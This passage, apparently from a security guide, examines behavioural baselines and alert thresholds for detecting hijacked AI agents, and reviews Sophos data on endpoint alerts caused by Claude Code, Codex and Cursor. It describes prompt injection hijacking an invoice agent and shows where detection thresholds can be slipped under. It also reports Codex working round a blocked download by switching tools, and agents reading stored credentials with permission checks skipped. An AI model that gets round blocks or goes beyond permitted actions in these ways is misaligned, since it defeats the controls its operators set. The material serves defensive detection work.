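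The third tier is the easiest for Exabeam because its software was built to monitor employees, and an agent with a regular account fits that design. Exabeam claims complete coverage of this tier, but it concedes elsewhere in the white paper that agents often use several kinds of credential and often lack the consistency it needs. In one of its examples, a malicious insider reconfigures a digital worker to steal customer data. Exabeam writes that baselining applies immediately, which can be true only if the digital worker has already completed its learning period.

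Coding agents fall into the second tier, where much of the product is unfinished. Exabeam can already detect a spike in a service account's activity or its first use of a tool. To detect a code-review agent that approves changes without first analysing them, it would need software that tags each action with the agent's identity, and that software was still in development. The white paper's sample detections mostly cover people's use of AI, such as the first time a user creates or shares an agent. In 2025, Povolny described agents as full entities with their own baselines, but according to the later white paper, not every environment represents them that way.

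### Which features still work for an agent

Working hours remain useful for the few agents that run on a schedule, since a run at noon is unusual for an agent that normally starts at two in the morning. *AEBA*, an article by Hunt, chief product officer of the UEBA vendor Securonix, still lists unusual operating times among the signals. An agent triggered by incoming email has no schedule, and its hours mostly reflect those of the people who write to it.

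An employee's network address suggests where she is, but an agent's address shows where its software runs, and one agent may run in several data centres at once. For an agent, impossible travel therefore doesn't imply a stolen password. The logs may also disagree about the address. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a series for the security company Red Canary, Graeber traced an email that an agent had sent for a user. The mail log showed an address belonging to Microsoft, and only the log of the underlying request showed the true origin. A better location feature might be the set of networks from which the agent's credentials normally connect.

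High speed is normal for an agent, and its total volume of activity rises with its workload, so neither is a reliable sign of compromise. An invoice agent might make 600 database queries on a quiet day and 6,000 at the end of the month. If it usually makes six queries per invoice, that ratio would stay level through the rush and rise only if the agent did something extra. Token counts are also unreliable, because one long document can raise them.

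An agent and its peers may not share a department or mailing list, so the software has to group agents by function. Povolny gives the example of marketing agents that suddenly start running code. In Entra, agents created from the same template share what Microsoft calls a blueprint ID, so they could form a ready-made peer group. But copies of an agent are less independent than human colleagues, and if a faulty update or a malicious shared document changes all of them at once, each will look normal beside the others.

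Role is more promising. In the TechRadar article, an Exabeam executive observes that a finance agent normally uses accounting systems, while access to personnel or software-development systems carries a different risk. An agent's role, unlike an employee's, comes from its instructions, permissions and tools, which a company can write down and compare with the logs. This comparison is useful for an agent with a narrow job, but new access means little for a general assistant that may search any company system.

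Exabeam acknowledges that an agent that runs for only hours or a few days never completes the learning period. Sharif's proposal for portable baselines might help. Pooling the history of all agents with the same blueprint would also help, but the pooled baseline would include every task that any of those agents had performed, so an action that is abnormal for one agent could look normal for the group.

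People seldom change how they work overnight, but an agent's behaviour can change within minutes when somebody installs a new model, edits its instructions or gives it a tool. If its daily tool calls then triple, the first few days may raise alerts. As those days enter the baseline, the average and standard deviation rise and the alerts stop, even if nobody has investigated them. The company could instead restart the learning period after each change, but with monthly changes and a 14-day learning period, the agent would have no mature baseline for nearly half the time.

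### An invoice agent opens the personnel database

Suppose an invoice agent has its own account and two months of history. It reads invoices from a mailbox, checks them against the supplier ledger and queues payments. At ten past three one Tuesday morning, it opens the personnel database for the first time and reads the bank details of 900 employees. The UEBA software might score the event like this, again with invented points:

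| Feature | Usual behaviour | Tuesday | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | any | 03:10 | 0 |
| Queries per invoice | average 6, standard deviation 0.5 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Systems opened | mailbox, ledger, payment queue | personnel database | 30 |
| Peers | none of five other finance agents uses it | same | 15 |
| Sensitivity | supplier data | employees' bank details | 20 |

The 0.2 extra queries per invoice are less than half a standard deviation, so query volume adds nothing to the score. The total of 65 exceeds the earlier threshold of 40, so the software opens a case. A human clerk reading the same records at that hour might have scored even higher.

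An attacker may have hidden instructions in a supplier's invoice, telling the agent to collect the bank details. Or the finance manager may have added a fraud check on Monday that compares suppliers' bank accounts with those of employees, since dishonest staff sometimes invent suppliers to pay themselves. The score is the same in both cases. Hunt acknowledges that a deviation may reflect misuse, compromise, configuration drift or a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

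The analyst would therefore read the invoice the agent was processing, find out where the bank details went and check whether anyone changed the agent's instructions on Monday. If the fraud check explains the access, the alert is a benign true positive. If the agent sent the details to an unknown address, the company needs to revoke the agent's credentials at once.

The baseline would not help if the hidden instructions told the agent to replace a supplier's account number with the attacker's. The agent would open the usual systems and make the usual number of queries, so every row in the table would score zero. To catch that theft, the company would need a control on the payment itself, such as confirming new bank details with the supplier.

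### When one account contains two baselines

The invoice agent is a favourable case because it has its own account. Suppose the accounts employee runs an agent under her own login. She downloads 20 files on an ordinary day, and on half of her working days the agent downloads another 400. The account now averages 220 downloads a day, with a standard deviation of about 200. A rule that fires at three standard deviations above average would have fired above 35 downloads when she worked alone, but now fires only above about 820. A thief with her password could take 500 files without triggering it.

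SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), an article from a security vendor, notes that the identity that invokes an agent may also differ from the identity under which it acts. An employee with few permissions may call an agent that accesses another service under the identity of the colleague who built the agent. That service's logs would then show many people's requests under the builder's identity, and an analyst who phoned the builder about an alert might be asking the wrong person.

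One agent can also appear as several entities. In an example from the white paper, an agent's call to a code repository appears under an API key, its database login under a service account and its email under a mailbox address. The UEBA software may build three partial baselines and miss the connection between three small anomalies. Exabeam describes linking such credentials automatically as ongoing research, and for now advises customers to standardise the credentials their agents use.

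Microsoft provides some of the data needed to separate these identities. According to Microsoft, Entra labels agents in both its sign-in logs and its audit records, and the audit records also name the agent's blueprint. Agents sometimes sign in with their own permissions and sometimes with a user's, so their records may appear in any of four sign-in logs. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules do not recognise the new agent types, so a company also has to update its rules.

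These fields did not always work when Graeber tested them in May 2026, while Entra's agent identities were still in preview. He had an agent add a new secret to another agent's blueprint, a step an attacker might take to keep access. The sign-in log identified the agent correctly, but the audit log labelled it `notAgentic` and left the blueprint blank. A search for agents in the audit log would have missed the action. Microsoft may have fixed this since.

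For the email sent on a user's behalf, the mail log contained both the agent's ID and the user's. Microsoft provides no explicit label for an agent acting for a person, so Graeber had to infer this from a combination of fields in the sign-in log. With both IDs, UEBA software could keep separate baselines for the employee, the agent and the pair. The pair's baseline would be the most specific, but it would take the longest to form because it includes only what they do together.

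Microsoft already builds some baselines for agents. Entra ID Protection, its service for detecting risky accounts, flags an agent that accesses an unfamiliar resource or signs in more often than usual. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whose account is already under suspicion, which links the two identities without merging them. Microsoft marks all of these detections as offline, meaning the service calculates them after the sign-in, so they may come too late to stop a fast agent. Sentinel's UEBA feature is less specific to agents. Microsoft's *Understand behavioral analytics* describes the entity it evaluates as a user, a host or a network address, so an agent's activity under its owner's login would probably count towards the owner's profile.

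### Whether existing analytics carry over

Sharad, writing for Splunk, argues that security teams already know how to build behavioural baselines for agents. They find the data, learn what is normal, choose features and test the result, just as they do to detect malicious insiders. Sharad sees getting records of the agent's activity as the main obstacle. Hunt takes much the same position for Securonix, which uses AEBA to mean Agent and Entity Behavior Analytics. This is not the same as Sharif's AEBA draft. The closest Sharad comes to evidence is a training session in which Splunk's product catches a simulated attack that Splunk prepared.

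The main objection to behavioural baselines is that an agent may have no stable normal behaviour. Sharad's own warning about judging agents by human or automation standards supports this objection, and according to the TechRadar article, agents' baselines can change at any point. Exabeam argues against fixed rules because the same workflow varies between runs. That variation also weakens a baseline built on sequences, yet Exabeam lists unusual sequences of tool calls among its signals.

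The answer probably depends on what the software measures. Forrest and colleagues also expected any given run of a program to produce a complete trace that had not been seen before, and they found regularity only in short stretches of the trace. An invoice agent may take its steps in a different order each night and still use the same three systems, so a baseline of which systems it uses could work even if a baseline of its step sequences fails. Sharad and Hunt's case is plausible for such agents but weaker for a coding agent that repairs a website one day and migrates a database the next.

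Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports on a 2026 survey by Abnormal AI, in which nearly half of the security professionals said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents. About two in five said theirs were very or extremely effective, and few fell in between. The split may partly reflect whether organisations have tried, since roughly half kept any baselines for agents.

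Other answers cast doubt on these self-assessments. About 72 per cent of respondents thought their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities than from people, yet 76 per cent had baselines for user sign-ins and only roughly half had them for agents, service accounts and API integrations. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to extending baselines. The article omits the number of respondents and how Abnormal AI selected them, and the company, which sells behavioural detection, benefits if readers conclude that they need more of it.

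Vendors could help settle the matter by publishing error rates. Exabeam's white paper and articles give none for agents, and neither do Hunt, Sharad or Microsoft's documentation of its agent detections. Povolny suggests that customers measure success by how quickly they detect and investigate misuse and by how far policy violations fall, but he leaves out false positives. He also claims Exabeam's product can tell an analyst's harmless test from an attempt to steal data. To check that claim, a buyer would need to know how many harmless sessions raised an alert, how many harmful ones did not, and how many agents finished their work before they had a baseline.

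## Choosing an alert threshold: a worked example

Suppose a company runs 2,000 AI agents, which complete 100,000 sessions a day, and 10 of those sessions do harm. The company's detector raises an alert on 90 per cent of harmful sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. All the numbers for this company are invented to illustrate what a vendor's error rates would mean for the people who read the alerts.

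### Why almost every alert is false

The detector catches 9 of the 10 harmful sessions. It also raises an alert on 1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. Precision is therefore 9 / 1,009, or 0.9 per cent. At ten minutes per alert, the company would need 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts to read them all.

The general formula is:

```
precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

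b = base rate, the share of sessions that are harmful   (0.0001)
d = detection rate, the share of those that are caught  (0.9)
f = false-positive rate                                 (0.01)
```

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, which Axelsson applied to security alerts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He begins with a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate for a disease affecting 1 person in 10,000, the same base rate as the company's. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is judging the result by the test's accuracy and forgetting how rare the disease is.

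Axelsson concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognise attacks does. The same is true of the company's detector. Catching all 10 harmful sessions would raise precision only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision. For half of its alerts to be true, the detector could raise only 9 false alerts a day, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.009 per cent, or 1 in 11,000 harmless sessions.

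In practice the company would not know its base rate. With 100 harmful sessions a day instead of 10, precision would be about 8 per cent, and with one it would be 0.09 per cent. Vendors' tests rarely help here. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. If half the sessions in a test set were harmful, the company's detector would have a precision of 99 per cent.

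Abbasi and colleagues also measured the effect on their own detectors, which score an agent's recorded tool calls. One detector combines counts of the tools used with features such as session length. Given one attacked session and one harmless one, it scores the attacked session higher about 88 per cent of the time. At the threshold they fixed during training, it caught 77 per cent of attacks and flagged 19 per cent of harmless sessions. Its precision was 7.6 per cent when 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, and 0.4 per cent when 0.1 per cent were. At the invented company, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 8 true alerts and 19,200 false ones a day.

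A detector that reads the full text of each session did far better, with no false positives in the main test. But Abbasi and colleagues traced this result to templates in the synthetic data, and the detector did no better than chance on a different benchmark.

The number of false alarms depends on the number of events checked as well as the false-positive rate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages that two kinds of user ran at very different false-positive rates. At 0.1 per cent, the maintainers of PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, had about two false alarms a day. A company with only 584 packages to check accepted a rate of 10 per cent and had about one a day. Likewise, a company with a handful of agents could tolerate a rate that would produce too many false alarms for a company with 2,000.

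### What analysts mean by a false alarm

So far, "false" has meant any alert on a harmless session, but analysts make a finer distinction. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The title comes from one lead analyst, who said that 99 per cent of his team's alarms were false positives but they still had to look at them. This was his impression, not a measured rate. Two survey respondents differed widely. One reported finding a real threat in 1 of every 100 alerts investigated, and the other in 50 of every 200.

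The interviewees used "false alarm" only for an alert with no real security event behind it. One analyst described a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The interviewees' term "benign trigger" means much the same as "benign true positive" in the CyberDefenders guide, such as a correct alert about an outdated version of Java that the organisation still needs. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99 per cent were benign triggers.

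The two kinds of error need different remedies. A better rule would not raise an alert when "drop table" refers to furniture. The Java rule is already accurate, so to remove its alerts the SOC has to list in the tool the machines that are allowed to run the old version. If most of the invented company's 1,000 false alerts come from agents doing authorised but unusual work, raising the threshold is a crude solution, because it also hides the same behaviour in unauthorised agents.

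*ADR* (2026), a paper on a monitoring system for AI agents in companies, reports results from real use. Analysts labelled 34 per cent of the sessions sent to them as true positives, 17 per cent as true but non-malicious and 49 per cent as false positives. The non-malicious sessions came mainly from the company's own security testers. The false positives were largely sessions with a lot of context, such as the analysis of a large codebase. Precision of 34 per cent is far better than the invented company's 0.9 per cent, partly because automated stages had already filtered the sessions and partly because exposed credentials, the most frequent true finding, are fairly common.

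It is unclear how many false alerts analysts can tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but he took studies of operators in power stations and factories to suggest that most would lose faith in an alarm long before half of its warnings were false. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed keep working even though a much larger share of their alerts is false, but they described losing respect for tools that do not explain their alerts. Their study is small, and most of the SOCs in it are British and in the security industry.

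### Setting a limit on file reads

The company now wants a simple rule that detects bulk theft by firing when an agent reads too many files in ten minutes. An agent reads an average of 100 files per ten-minute window. An engineer might assume that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events occurring at a constant average rate. In this distribution the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation is √100 = 10. A limit of 130 is three standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.17 per cent of windows would exceed it.

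But an agent's average rate is unlikely to be constant. It may read 20 files to answer a question and 300 to review a program. Suppose the average rate varies between windows with a variance of 5,000. The variance of the counts is then 100 + 5,000 = 5,100, and the standard deviation is about 71. If the counts roughly follow a gamma distribution, which has a long right-hand tail, about 27 per cent of windows have counts above 130.

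If all 2,000 agents worked around the clock, there would be 288,000 windows a day. The engineer would have expected about 490 alerts but would get about 77,000. To bring the alert rate down to 0.1 per cent, the company would have to raise the limit to about 465. With that limit, if a hijacked agent stole 300 files in an ordinary window, the total would be 400 and no alert would fire. The theft would raise an alert only if the agent was already reading more than 165 files for its normal work, which happens in about 16 per cent of windows.

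Real agents' workloads are at least as uneven. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The average session contained 101 tool calls, but the median was 25, and the busiest 1 per cent of sessions had more than 1,400. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with the same mean, the median would have been about 101 and only 1 per cent of sessions would have exceeded 125. The company could not copy a limit from these figures, because they count tool calls per session rather than file reads per ten minutes, and the sessions differ greatly in length. But they suggest that a limit derived from the average alone would fail badly.

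Distributions with the same mean and variance can also need different limits. Suppose two-thirds of windows contain small tasks that average 50 reads, one-third contain large tasks that average 200, and the counts within each type follow a Poisson distribution. The overall mean is again 100 and the variance again 5,100, but the limit for a 0.1 per cent rate is now about 240 instead of 465. The safest course is to record the counts for a few weeks without raising alerts and set the limit from the observed distribution.

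### One limit or many

The company could apply a single limit to every agent, set separate limits, or add file reads to other signals in a combined score.

| Method | What it gains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed limit | works from the first day and is easy to explain | thefts by agents that normally read few files |
| A limit per agent | suits agents with narrow, steady jobs | agents too new to have a history, and small thefts by agents with varied work |
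| A limit per task type | allows for large tasks without loosening the limit on small ones | harm in tasks with a wrong or missing label |
| A combined score | can detect several weak signs together | harm that appears in only one signal, or in none |

Setting a separate limit for each task type can catch thefts that a single limit misses. With one limit of 240, an agent on a small task could steal 150 files without triggering an alert, because its total would be only about 200. Limits of 73 for small tasks and 245 for large ones would catch the theft in either type and keep the false-positive rate at about 0.1 per cent.

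But someone has to label the tasks. If the label comes from the agent's description of its work, an attacker who controls the agent can choose the higher limit. The type of work also affects which actions are worth counting. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), coding tasks consisted mostly of shell commands, file reads and edits, while tasks that required research added many web searches. The mix also varied with the model, so changing the model may require new limits.

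Setting a separate limit for each agent takes a lot of data, even after the learning period that vendors such as Exabeam require. The company's agents average 50 sessions a day each. If 0.1 per cent of harmless sessions exceed an agent's limit, it would take about 20 days to observe a single case. At the rate of 0.009 per cent needed for half the alerts to be true, it would take more than seven months. Few agents will go that long without a change. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from the detector described earlier, to imitate new tools, the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 19 to 66 per cent at the same threshold.

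A combined score can reduce false alerts sharply if the signals are independent. Suppose the company alerts only when a session has both an unusual number of file reads and an unusual upload, each of which occurs in 1 per cent of harmless sessions and 90 per cent of harmful ones. If the two are independent, both occur in 0.01 per cent of harmless sessions, or 10 a day, and in 81 per cent of harmful ones, or 8 a day. Precision rises to about 45 per cent, but the company misses one more harmful session a day.

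But large tasks tend to involve many reads and large uploads. If a fifth of the harmless sessions with unusual reads also have an unusual upload, there are 200 false alerts a day and precision falls to 4 per cent, which is still more than four times the precision of a single signal. The analysts in Alahmadi and colleagues' study also trusted correlated alarms more than those from a single tool, especially when they had designed the rule themselves.

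### How long to count

Axelsson uses the term "unit of analysis" problem for the question of how much data a detector should examine before it makes a decision, and he avoids the problem by fixing the unit at ten audit records. The company has to choose a length of time. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per window, the 2,000 agents would produce 2,880 false alerts a day with one-minute windows, 288 with ten-minute windows and 48 with one-hour windows. A rate quoted per window is therefore of little use unless the vendor also states the window's length.

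Slow data theft is easier to detect over a longer window. Suppose an agent reads 10 files a minute on average, its counts follow a Poisson distribution, and a hijacker adds 2 reads a minute for an hour. For a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent or slightly less per window, the alert should fire above 21 reads in a one-minute window or above about 677 in a one-hour window. The one-minute rule has roughly a 30 per cent chance of firing at some point in the hour, and the one-hour rule has about a 94 per cent chance. Both rules would do worse if the counts varied more.

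The drawback of a long window is delay. In Zhu and colleagues' traces, the model took a median of 4.9 seconds to produce each step. *Coda* (2026), which analyses the same traces, gives a median of 0.2 seconds per tool call, though a tenth of calls took nearly 9 seconds or longer. At the median pace, an agent completes more than 100 steps in the ten minutes an analyst needs for one alert. If the SIEM totals the reads only at the end of each hour, the alert may come almost an hour after the files have gone.

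If the SIEM keeps a rolling count, updated with every new event, it can raise an alert as soon as the total passes the limit. A rolling count also avoids splitting a burst between two fixed windows, where 300 reads might count as 150 in each. The company could run a short rolling window for bursts alongside a long one for slow thefts, but each adds false alerts. Even an immediate alert may be too late, since one shell command can copy hundreds of files in a second. The agent's log would record that command as a single tool call, so the count has to come from the endpoint sensor.

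### Repeated alerts from one session

An agent that spends an hour reviewing a large program may exceed the limit in all six of its ten-minute windows. Without grouping, the analyst receives six alerts about the same work, and a rolling count could produce many more. The SIEM can use the session ID to group them into one case. Because the same program caused all six alerts, a scoring system should not add their points together as if they were independent evidence.

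Grouping can hide an attack if the SIEM suppresses everything after the first alert. An analyst may close the case at ten o'clock as a legitimate review, and at half past ten the agent may read a file containing hidden instructions and start uploading data. The SIEM should reopen the case when a different kind of signal appears or the count rises well above the level the analyst accepted. Abbasi and colleagues avoid repetition by scoring each session once, after it has finished, which suits an audit but cannot stop a session in progress.

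### Why blocking needs a higher threshold

An alert asks a person to look, while a block stops the agent's work, so mistakes cost different amounts. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out how to choose a threshold from those costs, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give a simplified form in which correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that a session is harmful, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a missed harm. Acting is the cheaper choice when:

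```
p  ≥  C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)
```

For the company, C_FN is the loss that the action could still prevent. An alert may arrive after some of the data has left, so it prevents less than a block does. With invented costs, the thresholds might be:

| Action | Cost if the session is harmless | Loss prevented if it is harmful | Act when p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert an analyst | $10 | $25,000 | 0.04% |
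| Block an ordinary agent | $2,000 | $50,000 | 3.8% |
| Block the agent that runs payroll | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |

An average alert from the company's detector has a 0.9 per cent chance of being true. That justifies ten minutes of an analyst's time but not blocking even an ordinary agent. The rule can also favour acting against a session that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

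The alert threshold of 0.04 per cent looks very low, since it would allow about 2,500 alerts for every true one. The rule assumes that another ten minutes of analyst time is always available for $10. A team of ten could read 480 alerts a day, fewer than half of the company's 1,009. If it chose them at random, it would reach only about 4 of the 9 true ones. Once the team is at capacity, each additional false alert may displace a true one and costs far more than $10. The company would do better to rank the alerts and have the team start with the highest scores.

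The rule also needs a real probability, which many detectors do not provide. Microsoft's UEBA score, for example, measures only abnormality. Even a detector that gives probabilities may have been trained on data in which attacks are more common than in practice. Elkan's correction for this assumes that only the base rate has changed. If a detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions gives a session a 90 per cent probability of harm, the corrected probability at the company's base rate is 0.09 per cent. That is high enough for an alert but far too low for a block. If a detector's probabilities are unreliable but it ranks sessions well, a method described by Ling and Sheng can be used to search past cases for the threshold with the lowest total cost.

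Much of the disruption from a false block falls on people outside the SOC. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that a false positive takes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a mistaken notice that the user must acknowledge interrupts somebody who did nothing wrong. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business because they do not trust their tools' alarms. Endpoint products often allow for this by separating rules that block from rules that only record, as in the Sophos data discussed in the next section.

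Caution about blocking also carries risk. Alahmadi and colleagues recount the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function.

A company can lower the cost of a false block by stopping a single action instead of the whole agent. If blocking an upload to an unapproved address costs $100 when the upload is legitimate and prevents a $50,000 loss when it is not, the threshold is a 0.2 per cent chance that the upload is illegitimate. An average alert from the company's detector would justify that block if it fired before the upload began.

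## A week of endpoint alerts set off by coding agents: Sophos, June 2026

The alerts at the invented company all came from one detector, but alerts on a real laptop come from many rules, each written to catch a particular kind of attack. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security vendor Sophos, reports which of these rules coding agents set off. Sophos researchers took seven days of data that the vendor's endpoint product recorded on customers' Windows machines in June 2026. They selected the detections on programs that an AI agent had started, directly or through other programs. The agents included Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

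The researchers counted machines rather than alerts, so a laptop on which a rule fired 300 times counts the same as one on which it fired once. This stops one busy developer from dominating the results, but it hides how many alerts the agents caused.

Sophos also reported rules that block an action separately from silent rules, which only record it. When it introduced an updated version of its detection engine, it ran the engine silently at first and then let a small number of rules block actions.

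### Which rules fired

Sophos groups its rules by the tactics in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE defines each tactic by what the attacker is trying to achieve. The table gives the shares Sophos published for the main categories.

| Category | What the attacker wants | Share of blocking hits | Share of silent hits |
|---|---|---|---|
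| Credential access | to steal account names and passwords | 56.2% | under 10% |
| Execution | to run malicious code | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evade | to hide, or to disable security tools | under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Command and control | to send instructions to a machine already broken into | under 4.1% | 34.0% |
| Disrupt | no single aim (Sophos's own category) | 4.1% | not applicable |

"Evade" probably corresponds to the tactic Defense Evasion, which MITRE split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

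These definitions all assume an attacker, but the rules respond to actions that agents also perform in ordinary work. Sophos says evasion and command and control are so prominent among the silent hits because of network calls, child processes (programs started by another program) and command-line patterns. A hit in either category doesn't mean that an agent was hiding or that an outsider was controlling it.

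The "Disrupt" category contains blocks by a feature called Adaptive Attack Protection. According to Walsh's *Context-sensitive defenses in Sophos Endpoint*, the feature switches on when the product detects an attacker working by hand on a machine. It then blocks actions that are usually benign but that attackers often abuse. In every case the researchers examined, the agent had tried to run a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious. A program that an agent had just compiled would have no reputation, but Sophos does not say where these programs came from or what made the product treat the machines as under attack.

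### Decrypting the browser's secrets

One rule, Creds_3b, accounted for 42.6 per cent of the blocking hits in the credential category. It fires when a program uses DPAPI, the encryption service built into Windows, to decrypt secrets that a browser has stored. These include cookies, small pieces of data that keep a user signed in to a website. A thief who copies them can often enter the user's accounts without a password. SpecterOps' *Dough No! Revisiting Cookie Theft* (2025) explains that any program running under the user's account could decrypt the cookies of Chrome and related browsers on Windows until Google changed the design in Chrome 127.

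In Sophos's published example, Claude Code was using gstack, a widely adopted pack of skills for coding agents. Its `/browse` skill lets an agent operate a browser. The process tree led from a command shell through the skill's program to PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, which called DPAPI to decrypt the data.

The likely reason is that gstack's *Setup Browser Cookies* instructions include steps for copying logged-in sessions from the user's real browser, so that the agent can test web pages behind a login. The user chooses which sites' cookies to import. Sophos considers the activity almost certainly benign but says the rule fired correctly.

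The rule was written to detect PowerShell decrypting browser secrets, and PowerShell did decrypt them, so "false positive" is a poor name for this alert. "Benign true positive" fits better if the developer asked for the import and her employer allows it.

The import is risky even if the developer meant well, because it puts working logins for real accounts into a browser that the agent controls. If the agent later opens a page containing a prompt injection, an attacker may be able to act through those accounts. An analyst who establishes good intent still has to decide whether to permit the import.

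### Listing stored passwords

In a second credential example, the intention is unclear. Claude Code shut down a series of browser processes and then ran a Python script, `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, that accessed the browser's stored credentials. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which shows which accounts have credentials stored in Windows Credential Manager but does not print the passwords. According to MITRE's *Windows Credential Manager*, this store holds credentials for websites, applications and devices. An intruder could use the list of accounts to choose what to steal next.

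Closing the browser first can have a technical purpose, even though it looks like an attempt to avoid notice. MichaelTheMay notes in *feat*, a proposal to add cookie import on Windows to gstack, that Chrome locks its cookie database while it is running, so the user has to close it first. Both a legitimate tool and a thief would face this lock.

Sophos does not report what the developer had asked for. She may have wanted to recover a forgotten password, or the agent may have gone looking for a login after another method failed. The agent was running with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which lets Claude Code act without asking for approval, so the developer probably did not approve the individual commands. Sophos says the listing alone would be enough for one of its analysts to call the customer. The alert can't be classed as a false positive or a confirmed threat until someone has asked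 the developer.

### Changing tools after a block

In the third example, Codex tried to download a Python installer from python.org, the language's official site. It used `certutil`, a Windows program for managing certificates that can also fetch files. Sophos's product blocked the command, and one second later Codex tried again with a different destination for the file. About ten minutes later it tried several more variations, and three seconds after those it switched to `bitsadmin`, a Windows program for managing downloads. A second rule blocked that too.

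Attackers favour both programs because they come with Windows, so an intruder doesn't need to bring in a suspicious tool. The two rules were written for this kind of abuse, and they identified the method correctly even though the installer was legitimate. If the developer was allowed to install Python, these alerts were also benign true positives. The rules' names, Lateral_1b and Exec_5a, suggest that Sophos files them under different tactics, lateral movement (moving from one machine to another) and execution. If so, two attempts at the same download counted towards different categories, which is one reason not to read much into the exact shares.

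The change of tool matters more than the download. If a security product blocks a command in an ordinary malicious script, the script usually fails or repeats the command. A human intruder works out what went wrong and tries something else. Defenders could therefore treat a change of method as a sign that a person was at the keyboard and would keep adapting until removed. This sign was useful but imperfect, since a script can be written with alternatives to try.

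According to Sophos, benign coding agents now routinely change methods too. A switch of tools after a block still suggests that something is adapting to it, but it no longer implies a human intruder.

The three-second switch might suggest that an agent was responsible, since few people work that fast, but the agent could be working for an attacker. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an intruder the company found in a customer's network in May. He was running about a dozen AI agents through Cursor to write malware and test it against endpoint products, and he later deployed ransomware. Seeing Cursor in the process tree would not have shown that this work was legitimate.

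Codex's persistence is also a problem in itself. A company blocks an action because it has decided that a program should not do it, and Codex looked for a way round the block. It may have had no harmful purpose, but a company could reasonably want to know about any agent that does this.

### Writing to the startup folder

Cursor set off a Sophos rule called Persist_2a when it used a PowerShell script to write a second script into the Windows startup folder. MITRE's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution* explains that Windows runs whatever is in this folder each time the user logs in, with that user's permissions. Many kinds of malware use the folder to survive a restart. The rule blocked the write. Writing to this folder is suspicious unless a trusted installer does it.

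The new file was called `Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly.vbs`, so the developer may have wanted a program called EZConvert to open at login. The rule had correctly detected a change that would outlast the agent's session. But Sophos did not have the contents of the script and could not confirm its purpose, so it is unclear whether the change was benign.

### Which rules to change

Sophos divides the rules into those that need adjusting for known agents and those that should keep firing whoever triggers them. Its clearest candidate for adjustment is Exec_16a, a rule more than five years old, written to catch malicious PowerShell commands lightly disguised with text formatting. For example, an attacker can assemble the word "download" from two fragments so that a search for the whole word fails. Agents now use similar formatting in PowerShell for ordinary reasons. Of all the examples, this comes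 closest to a plain false positive, because the formatting is harmless and hides nothing. Sophos has already narrowed the rule to reduce such alerts.

The behaviour that Sophos considers suspicious regardless of who started it includes:

- decrypting browser credentials with PowerShell
- extracting entries from Credential Manager
- writing to startup folders
- cycling through built-in Windows programs to download a file.

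The Hacker News, in its report on the study, treats an agent's repeated download attempts as noise that a company can usually remove by limiting the rule. The limit could depend on the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the download site. The article attributes this approach to Sophos, but Sophos lists the same behaviour among the things to keep flagging.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the company treats the download and the repeated attempts separately. It could allow installers from python.org and still raise an alert when an agent tries one blocked method after another. Exempting everything an agent starts would also exempt anything started by an attacker who took control of the agent.

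A company can also remove some causes of these alerts. Developers could give the browser skill test accounts instead of their own cookies, and administrators could supply Python through an approved installer. The Hacker News recommends disabling Claude Code's permission-skipping mode through managed settings if that mode produces the alerts. These changes would reduce interruptions from mistaken blocks without weakening the credential rules. They fit Sophos' general advice that customers decide what an agent may do on a machine and enforce those limits.

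### What a week of data can support

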